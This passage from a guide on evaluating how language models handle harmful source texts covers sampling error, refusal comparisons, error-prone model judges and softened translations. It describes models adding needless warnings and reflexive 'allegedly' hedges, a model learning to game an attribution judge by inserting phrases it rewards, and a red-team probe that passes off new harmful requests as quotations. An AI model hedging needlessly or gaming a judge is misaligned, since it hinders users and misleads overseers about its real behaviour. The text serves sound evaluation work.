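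1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.064

or about 6 percentage points either way. The model's refusal rate on similar texts therefore probably lies between 24% and 36%. Halving that range would take four times as many texts. Running the same 200 texts several times helps with a different problem, the chance variation in a model's replies, but it does not make the texts more representative.

Now suppose two models each refuse 60 requests in a cell where the user asks for a text to be polished.

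| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 200 | 200 |
| Refusals | 60 | 60 |
| Answers | 140 | 140 |
| Answers with added harmful detail | 7 (5%) | 35 (25%) |

When Model B answers, it adds harmful detail five times as often as Model A, though a test that counted only refusals would rate the two as equally cautious. The 20-point difference has an uncertainty of about 8 points either way, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The tester should also check which requests each model refused, since Model A might have refused the texts that are easiest to make worse. Comparing the models on the texts both answered would show whether this explains the difference.

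Using the same texts in every cell also makes it easier to detect small differences between channels. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 200 texts when the user pastes them and 76 when it fetches them, a difference of 8 percentage points. If the tester had used a different set of 200 texts for each channel, the uncertainty would be about 9 points, and the difference could be due to chance. With the same texts, the tester can count how many changed outcome. If the model refused 20 only when it fetched them and 4 only when the user pasted them, the uncertainty falls to about 5 points, and the channel probably does matter.

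### Judges that confuse mention with use

Scoring 7,200 replies by hand is expensive, so most testers would use another model as a judge. That judge may make the same mistake the test is meant to detect, as the moderation tool did in the study by Chu and colleagues when it could not tell a faithful translation of hate from new hate.

Even a fairly accurate judge can badly distort a low rate. Suppose 5% of replies really endorse the source, and the judge catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 10% of the others. It will report

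0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.14

or 14%, and about two-thirds of the replies it flags will be innocent. If the tester knows the judge's error rates, they can recover the true figure by subtracting the false-alarm rate and dividing by the difference between the two rates: (0.14 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.05.

The tester has to measure those error rates by hand, and separately for each kind of cell, because a judge that wrongly flags slurs more often when they are in quotation marks would make every model seem worse at quoting. Human labels can provide a good standard for comparison, at least on whether a reply contains harmful text. When two annotators independently labelled 600 replies for Chu and colleagues, their agreement was 0.89, where 1 is perfect. Annotators may agree less often on endorsement, which is subtler.

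Language adds another source of error. *Translate, then Detect* compared a small general model with a simple classifier that read English translations of posts. The model was worse at judging whether posts were toxic in six of the seven languages with little text online. A tester scoring letters in Igbo or Amharic should therefore hire people who read those languages to score at least a sample.

The judge should see the source, the request and the reply together, and answer narrow questions that require comparing the texts, such as "Does the reply contain a threat that is not in the source?" If the question is just "Is this reply harmful?", the judge may react to the neighbour's slurs.

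### False quotations, reflexive caveats and softened translations

Testers can measure what harmful content a user can get from a model by falsely claiming to quote something, though they cannot fairly expect the model to detect every such lie. They present new harmful requests as if they were quotations, for instance by claiming that a letter had a second page and asking the model to restore it. Any threat in the restored page is harmful detail the model added, whether or not the first page was genuine.

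A model that writes "allegedly" in every sentence could keep nearly all its attributions and score well without understanding the distinction. The test therefore needs control texts that report settled facts, such as the date of a court hearing, and should count unnecessary doubt about them as an error. It should also count unnecessary warnings as errors. A note that the letter contains racial abuse may help the tenant before she reads it, but repeating it after every paragraph would only get in her way.

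Softened translations are the hardest error to score, as Wuhrmann and colleagues found when their AI judges disagreed about them. Using another model to translate the text back is also unreliable, because the second model might restore a threat that the first had weakened, or weaken it further.

A better check starts with translations by people. The tester copies them, weakens one phrase in each copy, so that "I will hurt you" becomes "you could get hurt", and mixes the copies with the unaltered translations. Only a judge that reliably finds the weakened phrases should score the models' translations. For the most serious threats, native speakers of each language could rate how frightening the version in their language is, without seeing the other version.

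The test also loses value if a developer trains on it. Sutradhar and Roger warn that they could trust their measure of a model's beliefs less after rewarding the model for not naming its source. A model rewarded by the attribution judge might similarly learn to insert "according to the letter" wherever the judge looks for it, even before claims the letter never made. Developers should therefore keep the test texts out of training and use a different judge to calculate rewards. They should also have people regularly compare some replies with their sources, because a false attribution can look exactly like an accurate one.
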